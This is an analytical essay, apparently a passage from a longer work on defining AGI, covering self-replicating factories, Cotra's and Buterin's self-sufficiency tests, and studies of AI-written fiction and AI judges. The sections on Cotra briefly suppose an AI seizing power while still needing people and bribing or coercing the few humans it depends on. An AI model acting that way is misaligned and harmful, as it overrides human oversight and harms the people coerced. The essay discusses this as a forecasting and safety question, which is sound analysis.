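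If every factory makes one copy a year, one seed becomes 1,024 factories after ten years of copying. Freitas and Zachary (1981) also considered what would happen if all the factories worked together on each new one. One factory would finish the first copy in a year, two would finish the next in half a year, three in a third of a year, and so on. The time for one working factory to grow to N + 1 factories would be:

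time in years = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N

At this rate, output would reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years and 4 billion after 18, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. But the formula assumes that factories can divide the work perfectly. A thousand factories would have to build the next one in under nine hours, including the time to cast metal, let it cool and move it into place. Freitas and Zachary present this as the best case.

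The study assumed the seed's mass and copying time. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much. Estimates of the power needed ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary call the design a proof of principle and its numbers "crude estimates". Nobody has built such a factory, so the study is evidence that the idea is consistent with known engineering but doesn't show that the factory would work.

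### Closure

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its needs that it meets itself. Freitas and Merkle distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A system has full closure of matter if it can make all its materials and parts, of energy if it can power the process, and of information if it can control the process without help. The NASA team aimed for full closure of matter and energy, but allowed that people on Earth might operate the factory by remote control. Such a factory could copy itself without being intelligent, because its operators would do the thinking.

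Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that a system could make 90% to 96% of what it needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", by analogy with vitamin C, which most vertebrates make but humans have to eat.

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of the mass of each copy of itself, so each copy needs 4 tonnes from outside. Growing from one factory to 1,024 takes 1,023 copies, and therefore 4,092 tonnes of imports. If the number of factories doubles every year, just over half of that (2,048 tonnes) has to arrive in the tenth year. The total is still only 4% of the 102,300 tonnes that would have to be shipped if all 1,023 factories were imported complete.

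But if those 4 tonnes are chips, the hardest part of the work happens outside the system. Chip-making equipment can weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chips it makes at a time, according to Freitas and Merkle, which is why microelectronics usually comes first on lists of vitamin parts. A system with 96% closure by mass can therefore be unable to finish another copy without chips from outside. Weighting by mass is as questionable here as giving every task equal weight in a coverage score.

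The last few per cent of closure can also require far more raw material than the rest. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil would have to be processed for each tonne of new factory. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry uses, 14 tonnes of soil would be enough for more than 90% closure, but full closure would take nearly 3,000 tonnes because some of the elements are so rare in the soil. The lunar factory's design needs only 18 elements, which reduces the figure for full closure to 45 tonnes. So redesigning a system around common materials might be a better way to make it independent than copying existing industry.

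Engineers close a gap by adding a machine, but the new machine may contain parts that the factory can't make either. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, *r* new kinds. The total is:

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + ...)

If *r* is 0.5, the factory ends up with 2,000 kinds of part, and if it is 0.9, with 10,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't reach closure. The factory also has to make enough of each kind of part, and make them fast enough. If its chip plant needs three years to make the chips for one copy, the factory can't copy itself in one year, however quickly it makes everything else.

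Full closure is possible in principle, because human industry already has it. American factories as a group can make more factories. As one engineer quoted by Freitas and Merkle asks, "where else did they come from?" Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, by contrast, took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. It had nearly full closure for making cars, but it didn't make more plants like itself. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient industrial economy could be, and the existing one relies on people throughout.

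### Industry without people: Buterin and Cotra

Buterin and Cotra both ask what would happen if those people disappeared. In a post on X, reproduced by the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, Buterin proposed that an AI is AGI if it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans had suddenly vanished and it had been given robot bodies. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference many people feel between the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly needs human input, and a self-sufficient form of life. He uses "superintelligence" for something stronger, AI so good that people add nothing by working with it. He thinks chess AI reached that point only within the past decade.

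Cotra described her milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. It consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power supply and robots they depend on. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. She offers the milestone as a replacement for "AGI", a term she tries to avoid because it is so easy to water down.

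Both proposals require the machines to rebuild the whole industry, but they differ in what the machines start with. Suppose an AI could operate every machine in a power station, but the station still has human crews and no robots. The AI could qualify as AGI under Buterin's definition, which gives it robot bodies. It would probably fail Cotra's test because the power might go out before it could build any robots, although she acknowledges that it might find a creative way around the problem.

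Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. It also suits her purpose of forecasting whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon shut down too. But an AI might seize power while it still needed people for some physical work, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

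Dependence on deployment is a disadvantage in a test of intelligence. An AI population could become self-sufficient the day a fleet of robots arrives, without any change in the software. Buterin's definition avoids this problem, but only by relying on an imaginary situation that nobody can set up.

### When self-sufficiency might arrive

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years of January 2026 and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, she debates this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

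Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about how quickly machines can take over physical work. Lee points to the sidewalk delivery robots he saw at a university six years earlier. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, perhaps because of the cost of maintaining them. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, and that general-purpose robots will handle most of the remaining tasks once the software improves.

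Lee also doubts that AI systems would have enough knowledge to reproduce themselves. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Much of what the workers know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing, isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could learn the rest by trial and error.

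The profit motive is a good reason to expect AI in chip plants, where demand for AI chips is straining production. It is a weaker reason to expect AI in the thousands of less profitable businesses that supply parts and materials, and a self-sufficient population would need all of these businesses or substitutes for them. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots could do work that nobody had bothered to automate separately, so her forecast depends heavily on such robots arriving soon. She also thinks that very intelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, which would make the history of sidewalk robots irrelevant. But this would require scientific discoveries that nobody has made yet, so it is hard to predict when it might happen.

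### Counting the people a system still needs

Cotra suggests measuring self-sufficiency by the number of people needed to keep the AI population going, since nobody can test it by removing everyone from the world. That number could change gradually, and she guesses it is currently in the tens of millions. She would like someone to map the whole production chain, from mines to data centres, and record what people and robots each do at every stage.

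The number of people an AI depends on matters for safety well before it reaches zero. An AI that depended on a million people would need something like a functioning society. If it needed only a few hundred, it might be able to bribe or coerce them. How skilled those people have to be also matters. Cotra imagines people doing unskilled work with cameras on their heads while an AI gives them instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but would take far more than thousands of people because the work is so spread out. For example, if a mine in Chile needs one person for 1% of the work, that person has to be there.

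A company could also run a smaller test by locking people out of part of the chain, such as a data centre or a chip plant, for a year and recording every delivery, human repair and outside instruction. The record would show what the system depended on, including jobs nobody had thought to list. To test replacement as well as repair, the trial would have to outlast the equipment, which for many machines means years. A locked chip plant that still receives chemicals and spare parts is running without replicating itself.

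### Whether replication requires intelligence

A system can replicate itself without being intelligent. Some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes from simple nutrients, and have better closure than any factory. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann regarded mere self-replication as trivial because even crystals do it. He was interested in how machines could produce more complex descendants. His own machine follows its tape, and Freitas and Gilbreath observe that it makes a copy "without really understanding what it is doing". Computer viruses also copy themselves without understanding.

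Passing this test isn't necessary for human-level intelligence in an individual either, because every human would fail it. No single person can rebuild industry, or even make a modern chip starting from sand. People do reproduce biologically, but they don't need to know how an embryo develops to do it, so this isn't evidence of their intelligence.

If the standard for AGI is everything humanity as a whole can do, including physical work, then a system must be able to rebuild all of this industry, because people built it. It would not need to have the robots for that work.

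Replicating a whole industry over a long period also seems to require much more than following a tape of instructions. Machines wear out in unexpected ways. Von Neumann pointed out in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that a damaged membrane in a living thing will rebuild itself, while a vacuum tube with a short circuit will not, so something else has to find and fix the fault. Cotra adds that the machines would eventually run out of familiar ores and energy sources and need to find new ones. They might also have to cope with pollution from their own factories, or prepare for solar storms that could knock out power grids. In her view, this would take new science, eventually far beyond what people know.

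Long-term survival in a changing world doesn't prove that a system is intelligent. Life on Earth has survived ice ages and asteroid impacts over billions of years, mostly without any planning or research, because organisms vary and the better-adapted ones leave more descendants.

But evolution needs many generations. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes can go through about 26,000 generations in a year, while NASA's factory would go through one. If a new fault threatened to shut down every factory within a month, evolution would be too slow to produce a fix. Some part of the system would have to work out the cause and find a remedy. It might do this by trying thousands of designs in a simulation, much as evolution does, but that would count as research. The speed of the response is therefore better evidence of intelligence than survival. A useful test would introduce faults that the designers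 had not prepared for and measure how long the system took to recover.

Even a quick recovery might not come from one general system. An industry could consist of thousands of specialised machines, none able to do another's job, like the "Kludge AI" that MIRI refuses to call generally intelligent. This seems more plausible for routine work than for unexpected problems, since nobody can build a specialist for a problem nobody has foreseen. If Lee is right that specialised machines leave a small remainder of work for people, a machine replacing those people would most need to be general. Success would still be evidence about the machines as a group, so to find out whether any single one was general, an evaluator would have to give it new problems from different parts of the industry.

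The machines' generality would also be mostly technical. They would need to know a lot about geology, chemistry, metalworking, electricity and computing, and to coordinate with each other. Because Cotra's test removes all the people, the machines would not need to be able to calm a frightened patient, teach a class or make anyone laugh.

The test case has the ability to rebuild the industry it runs on, but it would still fail Cotra's test if people hadn't first given it enough robots and factories. Buterin's definition assumes the machine has robots, but requires it to continue civilisation, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a civilisation that can no longer produce a good novel has continued.

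## Judging work that has no objective score: the novel

The system in the test case can't write a good novel. People have to confirm this by reading the book and judging it, because no program can do it for them. That takes hours, and readers often disagree. Such slow, disputed checking also helps explain why a machine might learn bookkeeping long before it learned to write fiction well.

### Why checkable work is easier to learn

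A sudoku that takes half an hour to solve takes a minute to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. A team may need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly tell whether it works. Some tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Others take longer to check. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

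People can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a mathematics exam quick to mark, and a thorough set of test cases makes a computer program quick to check.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
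- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Checkers can handle many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

A novel has almost none of these properties. Readers disagree about which novels are good, so one group can rank several drafts and another may rank them differently. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes one person 6 hours and 40 minutes to read.

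The time needed to read a novel matters because training by automatic reward takes an enormous number of attempts. If a program can check each attempt in one second, checking a million takes 278 hours on one computer, or 17 minutes on a thousand. If each attempt is a novel, reading them all takes 6.7 million hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 3,000 people.

Wei supports his law by noting that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so his evidence includes few such tasks. Developers can also train a model without anything to check the quality of its output. Language models, for example, learned to write fluent sentences by predicting text that people had already written. The law gives a plausible reason to expect slower progress in fiction than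 in programming, but it doesn't show that AI can't learn to write good fiction.

### Sales and prizes

Sales are easy to count but, as *Moby-Dick* showed, they are a poor guide to quality. Sales figures also leave out much of the fiction that machines now write. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) finds that more than a third of the conversations in a public dataset of anonymised ChatGPT conversations included some form of fiction, such as original stories, role-play or fan fiction. These users may not be typical, but a story that someone generates and reads privately does not appear in sales figures, however good it is.

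Machine-written novels are also on sale, often without a label. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) reports that the AI-text detector Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated, a figure that had risen by 41% in a year. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the popular horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged about 78% of it. The author blamed an acquaintance she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version, according to The Telegraph India's *To be, or not to be*. If she is right, an author may not know how much of her own book a machine wrote.

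Prizes seem a better measure because experienced readers award them for quality, though the judges usually see only the finished work. *Could Orwell's Novel-Writing Machine Actually Write a Good Novel?* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) notes that Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, admitted that she had used ChatGPT. Her win shows that a novelist who uses a machine can write a prize-winning book, but it doesn't show that the machine could write one by itself.

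The disputed cases of 2026 are even harder to use as evidence. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, removed a novel by Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after allegations of AI use, according to The Indian Express' *When AI vies for literary glory*. He said he had used AI for research but not in the writing, according to Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. The short story "The Serpent in the Grove" beat 7,806 rivals to a regional Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The writer who publicly accused it of being machine-made gave his reasons in New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), including its odd similes and Pangram's rating of "100% AI written". The Commonwealth Foundation investigated, said it was satisfied that the author had not used AI, and made the story the overall winner. The Caine Prize for African Writing has opened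 an investigation into its 2026 winner, whose agency maintains that the work is his, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature*.

Even a proven win by a machine would be weak evidence unless we also knew how many machine entries had lost. If machines had written 1,000 of the 7,807 Commonwealth entries and the judges had picked the winner at random, a machine would still have won about one time in eight.

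### How far readers agree

Asking many ordinary readers removes the dependence on a small jury, but these readers agree little. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, analysed 566,121 star ratings that 67,012 users of the website Goodreads gave to 49,674 books. Differences between books accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between raters, some of whom are more generous than others, accounted for 30%. Most of the rest depends on how a particular reader reacts to a particular book, or on chance.

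Averaging ratings helps, but it takes many readers. If books account for 3.5% of the variation, it takes about 110 readers for their average rating to correlate at 0.8 with the average from another 110. Among experienced reviewers, defined as users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, books accounted for 7.7% of the variation, which reduces the number needed to about 48.

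Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that it is reasonable to treat a book's quality as existing only for an individual reader, which goes further than their data support. Publishers had already rejected most of the manuscripts that nearly everyone would dislike, and readers had then chosen books they expected to enjoy. If the same readers also had to rate randomly chosen rejected manuscripts, differences between books would presumably matter much more. Some Goodreads users also rate books they haven't read. The result is still a reason for caution when comparing a competent machine novel with a competent human one, because readers disagree about books in that range.

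Some of the disagreement may come from using one word for several qualities. Feldkamp, Thomsen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Literary Quality*, compared expert and popular measures of nineteenth- and twentieth-century novels. The measures fell into groups, according to Center for Humanities Computing's *New Publication*, so the team prefers to speak of literary "qualities". Different kinds of readers still tended to agree on which books were classics. An evaluator who asks "Is this a good novel?" should therefore say whether they mean a book that people enjoy, one that critics admire, or one that people might still read in fifty years, which nobody can test on a new book.

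Readers also react to things outside the text. Van Dalen-Oskam's *The Riddle of Literary Quality* compared almost 14,000 Dutch readers' opinions of novels with a computer analysis of the same novels, and found unconscious biases in how the readers judged quality. A reader who knows that a machine wrote a book could easily have a similar bias for or against it.

### AI judges

An AI judge can read a novel in minutes, which would solve the problem of time, but whether its scores mean anything depends on what it is comparing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a language model score the same stories, some by human authors and some by AI, on 11 aspects of creativity. The people rated the AI stories higher on authenticity and elaboration, with no statistically significant difference on the other aspects. The AI judge strongly favored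 the AI stories and gave every one of them a perfect score on several aspects, including originality and value.

This is a serious problem for training as well as testing. A developer could use such a judge's scores as an automatic reward, but a model learns only if some of its attempts score higher than others. If every story gets full marks for originality, the model can't learn from those scores to be more original.

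*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Its AI judge agreed with human annotators 89.9% of the time on 100 samples, while the annotators agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. On measures of quality, the judge differed from the annotators slightly more than they differed from each other. Both results can be true, because a judge may be good at comparing machine stories with each other and still overrate them as a group. A developer could use such a judge to choose between versions of a model, but it would be misleading in any contest between machine and human writers.

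Length also makes a novel hard to judge. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used an AI judge to list the contradictions in machine-written stories. When the judge read whole stories, the number it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar amount again at 100,000. The number fell because the judge failed to list every contradiction in such long texts, not because the stories had improved. Contradictions are among the easiest faults in a novel to check, so an AI judge's verdict on a whole book's pacing or depth deserves even less trust.

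### Machine prose against trained writers

The most informative experiment on the quality of machine prose had human readers judge short passages. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Both groups received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

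For the second part of the experiment, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each author, which means they trained the existing model further on that author's excerpts. They left the original passages that the writers and models had to emulate out of the training data.

The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. They saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. For style, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the closer match. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI. (The paper reports odds ratios, which look more extreme because each is the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 8.16, for example, corresponds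 to 74%.)

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, match to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| Lay readers, match to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, experts clearly preferred the human writing, while lay readers of the same passages slightly preferred the machine's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's writing, though the experts' preference on quality was modest.

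Experts also agreed with each other far more than lay readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On writing quality before fine-tuning, kappa was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for lay readers. If both passages were equally popular overall, a kappa of 0.08 would mean that two lay readers picked the same one 54% of the time. After fine-tuning, the experts' kappa rose to 0.67. So the experts mostly agreed on which AI passages were better than the human ones and which were worse, and the 58% did not come from a near-even split on every pair.

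This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed habits that annoyed experts, such as clichés. Pangram identified 97% of the passages written from instructions alone as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. The result also bears on Wei's law, because readers judged the writing good even though the models were fine-tuned to imitate good prose, without any score for quality.

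The fine-tuned models wrote only one passage for each author, so thousands of judgements in that part of the experiment rest on 30 AI texts. The researchers told the writers and models what should happen in each passage, which is much of what a novelist has to invent. The human writers also had to imitate someone else, and might have written better in their own voices. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the AI significantly outperformed the human writers on quality for 21 of the 30 authors, but this result combines the judgements of 21 lay readers and three experts for each pair, so it mostly reflects lay taste. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models, presumably with ones that write better.

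*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal with 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI's in 62% afterwards. The researchers interviewed the expert writers and found that some had lost confidence in their own idea of good writing. The two papers share a design and probably the same experts, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that more than 86,000 readers took a blind quiz in the New York Times, and 54% preferred the AI passages. With that many readers, the figure is very precise for the passages in the quiz, but not for AI writing in general.

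### From passages to books

None of these experiments tests whether a machine can write a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend short passages because they isolate the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain throughout a longer work, and because people also write novels piece by piece. Both points are true, but a 100,000-word novel needs about 222 passages of 450 words, and they have to fit together. A reader of one passage can't tell whether the ending follows from the beginning, whether a character changes believably, or whether the same striking image turns up in every chapter. The researchers acknowledge that the models of the time could not sustain a long narrative.

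Machines have since become better at writing long texts. Wan and Chen built a system that writes up to 100,000 words, chapter by chapter, from an outline. After each chapter, the model updates a record of each character's location and knowledge, past events, and unresolved plot points, such as an unexplained clue. It can also search earlier chapters and correct them. Producing one book-length story with DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $1.32 on average.

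The AI judge found about 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words near the end of the longest stories, only slightly more than in stories a tenth as long. If that rate held throughout, a 100,000-word novel would contain around 70 contradictions. The judge also gave the writing about 9.2 out of 10 at that length, but high scores from an AI judge are weak evidence that machine fiction is good, especially here, because the judge came from the same family as one of the two models it was judging. Wan and Chen used no human readers and compared their system only with other ways of generating stories, so their work doesn't show how it would compare with published novels.

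Developers can at least measure the contradictions. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced the benchmark that Wan and Chen extended. Because developers can check for such faults, Wei would expect training to remove them.

The sameness of AI stories may be harder to remove. Russell and colleagues took 10,272 published short stories, inferred a writing prompt from each, and had five AI models write stories of about 5,000 words from the same prompts. They described every story by its narrative choices, ignoring prose style. A program using only those choices scored 93.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy at telling human stories from AI ones. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human stories had more flashbacks and morally ambiguous choices. The stories from all five models clustered together, and the human ones were more varied.

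A recognisable story can still be good, and many good novelists have habits. Sameness matters because a reader may enjoy the first tidy plot with a clear moral but be bored by the tenth, and can't notice the repetition from a single machine story. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) compared AI-generated chapters with high-status novels and found that, by its measure, the AI texts were less alike among themselves than the human ones. Vocabulary only weakly distinguished the two groups. Wilkens gave the models invented author biographies to write from, which may have supplied some of the variety. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the sameness by varying the instructions, though similarity of wording is different from similarity of plot.

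Wilkens also reviews earlier studies of poems and short stories, which found AI writing "both shallow and narrow". In one 2024 study, stories by language models passed three to ten times fewer tests of creativity than stories by successful professional authors. Those models are now obsolete, but he adds that no current system has been shown to produce high-quality, book-length fiction that reliably follows a specified style or cultural setting. Wan and Chen's later results don't change that, because their study had no human readers.

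The closest thing to a long reading test comes from translation. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) describes how 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of the same 8,000-word excerpts, about 30 pages each, reading both versions in full as they would a published book. They preferred the human translations, though they struggled to tell reliably which version was the AI's. The original author had supplied the plot and characters, so the study tests prose rather than invention, but it does show that people can do a blind comparison over many pages.

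### A bet and a forecast

Two earlier attempts to settle the question use prizes and sales. On 30 December 2024 the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks. One task is to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction", with little or no human involvement. Others include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus stakes $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, all for charity. They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of the generality in AGI.

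The two men will choose a panel of judges together and give it broad discretion and months to decide. This is a sensible way to settle a bet, but the panel must work out what "Pulitzer-calibre" means. The standard is also very high, since most published novelists never reach it. The terms allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. A good editor can transform a manuscript in ten weeks, so the judges will have to decide how much of that effort can go into the book before the human involvement is no longer "little". Brundage needs only eight tasks, so he could win even if no machine could write a good novel.

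The AI Impacts surveys instead asked researchers when AI would be able to write a novel or short story good enough to make the New York Times best-seller list. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2049. The researchers answered before large language models existed, so the date is mainly of historical interest. The criterion still depends on judgment, although it looks more objective than the bet's because anyone can read the list. Someone would have to decide whether an unpublished manuscript was good enough to make it. If the book actually had to appear on the list, the criterion would only test sales.

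### A test that evaluators could run

A usable test would compare whole novels and settle every disputed point in advance. Its rules might be these:

1. The system writes complete novels, and readers get the whole text.
2. The evaluators record every instruction, correction and edit that a person supplies.
3. The evaluators enter every novel the system finishes, or publish how many drafts there were and who chose among them.
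4. They pair each machine novel with a human one of similar length and genre.
5. Expert and lay readers compare the pairs without knowing who wrote which, and the evaluators report the two groups separately.
6. The evaluators publish the pass mark before anyone starts reading.

The record of human help matters because a person can supply the plot, reject weak chapters and rewrite the ending even if the machine types every word. The organisers of the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a new French prize for AI fiction, similarly require entrants to submit their prompts and describe their process, according to Prospect. The evaluators should also check the novels against existing books, because a machine could otherwise do well by lightly rewording a forgotten masterpiece.

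Choosing the best of many drafts can hide how often a system fails. Suppose a system writes a good novel once in every 100 attempts. If it writes 300, there is a 95% chance that at least one is good, but someone has to spend 2,000 hours reading them all to find it. Human novelists throw away drafts too, so forbidding selection altogether would be unfair. But the choice is part of the system's ability only if the system makes it, because an editor who picks the best draft has done some of the work.

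The choice of human novels determines what "good" means in the test. Comparing the machine's novel with randomly chosen published ones would show whether it can write an ordinary novel. To test whether it can write a good one, the evaluators might use novels that respected publishers have accepted but not yet released, so that no reader recognises them and no model has trained on them. They would need proof that people had written these books, such as dated drafts. An AI detector would not be enough, because Pangram detected so few of the passages written by fine-tuned models.

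The number of pairs depends on how small a difference the evaluators want to detect. Suppose readers would truly prefer the machine's novel 40% of the time, and the evaluators want an 80% chance of showing that this differs from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of independent comparisons is then:

((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4))² ≈ 194

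The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The evaluators would need about 780 to tell 45% from 50%.

With too few comparisons to reveal a difference, a poor system can look as good as the human writers. The pass mark should therefore require positive evidence, such as at least 92 wins out of 194 comparisons. A system that readers preferred 40% of the time would reach this mark only about 2% of the time, while one equal to the human novels would reach it nearly 80% of the time. Because a preference is only relative, readers should also say whether they would call each novel good.

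Adding readers is no substitute for adding books. If one machine novel happens to be excellent, everyone who reads it will tend to prefer it, and their agreement is mostly information about that novel. Suppose the verdicts of two experts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.4, close to the agreement on quality that Chakrabarty and colleagues found before fine-tuning. The number of independent comparisons that a set of verdicts is worth is roughly:

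pairs × readers per pair ÷ (1 + (readers per pair − 1) × 0.4)

By this formula, 194 experts who all read the same pair provide only about 2.5 independent comparisons. With five experts for each pair, the evaluators would need 101 pairs and 505 readings. Using one expert for each pair would cut the readings to 194, but the evaluators would have to find 194 suitable human novels.

Reading two 100,000-word novels takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, so 194 comparisons need about 2,600 hours, or 5,200 for both kinds of reader. That is a lot, but experts already spend roughly 2,000 hours testing one model on GDPval. A few readers should also read several novels by the same system, since nobody else would notice if the novels all had the same plot.

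Lay readers and experts may well disagree, as they did over the passages written from instructions alone. A company could then say that lay readers preferred its novels and a critic could say that experts did not, and both would be correct. The evaluators should therefore state beforehand whether a system must satisfy lay readers, experts or both to pass.

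## Whether a system that cannot write a good novel can still be AGI

A hypothetical system can do every task that can be scored and can build more copies of itself, but it can't write a good novel. Even if it does the scorable tasks better and more cheaply than people do, whether it is AGI depends on the definition.

| Definition | Is the test case AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Undetermined | Nobody has counted how much paid work is scorable |
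| DeepMind's levels | Yes | ChatGPT already ranked as "Emerging AGI" in 2023; the choice of tasks decides how much higher the test case ranks |
| Psychometric score | Yes | Nearly all the items have checkable answers, and the writing test goes no further than an essay |
| Learning efficiency | Undetermined | It would solve every ARC puzzle, but Chollet set no cut-off |
| All tasks | No | Writing good novels is a task that some people do |
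| All occupations | No | Novelist is an occupation |
| Two-hour Turing test | Yes | Anyone can count the judges' wrong guesses, and nobody can write a novel in two hours |
| Self-sufficiency | Undetermined | It could run the industry it depends on, but Cotra's test also requires the robots and factories to exist already |

The psychometric "yes" is slightly overstated, because a few items depend on a listener's opinion, such as how natural a synthetic voice sounds. But GPT-5 already had two of the three points for voice, so these items are unlikely to keep a much stronger system from passing. In the Turing test, a judge could ask for a page of fiction, but a poor page wouldn't show that the writer was a machine, since most people would write a poor page too.

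Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, explains that such differences between definitions once seemed unimportant because AI might have progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. Very uneven progress tests whether the differences matter.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several definitions of AGI to the common argument that the AI of 2023 to 2025 was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many separate cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance at a chosen set of tasks could confirm this. The psychometric score and Chollet's measure did not, DeepMind's levels gave "Emerging", and the economic definition gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person selected, scored and applied the definitions, so this is a worked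 example rather than an independent finding. The test case does better on the psychometric score than those systems did because their worst gap was in long-term memory, which evaluators can check.

### "Most" and "all"

O\*NET puts novelists in the occupation "poets, lyricists and creative writers", one of more than 900. If this were the only occupation the test case couldn't do, it would cover about 99.9% of them, which is "most" but not "all". Changing "most" to "all" in OpenAI's charter would therefore change the result to "no". The result under the AI Impacts definition would change from "no" to "undetermined" if "every task" became "most tasks".

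Whether the test case is AGI under the charter remains open, and the answer depends far more on how much other work can be scored than on the novel. If people spend 70% of their paid hours on scorable tasks, the test case outperforms them at most work regardless of the other 30%. If the figure is only 40%, the system also has to outperform people in more than a sixth of the remaining hours. The work that can't be scored includes parts of nursing, teaching and management. It also includes many office documents, which is why GDPval relies on experts' preferences.

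### The case for requiring the novel

The simplest argument for requiring AGI to write a good novel comes from the word "general". People write good novels, so a machine that can't write one lacks part of the human range, and anyone who allows this exception has to explain where the exceptions stop.

In the discussion of *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader made the related argument that a definition should exclude most humans, because people with unusual abilities are responsible for everything interesting that humanity does. The reader added that the public has read for years about the dangers of AGI and will expect anything with that name to pose them. This is a good reason for a high standard, but it doesn't single out novels, because a system that could design weapons and run an army would be dangerous even if it wrote badly.

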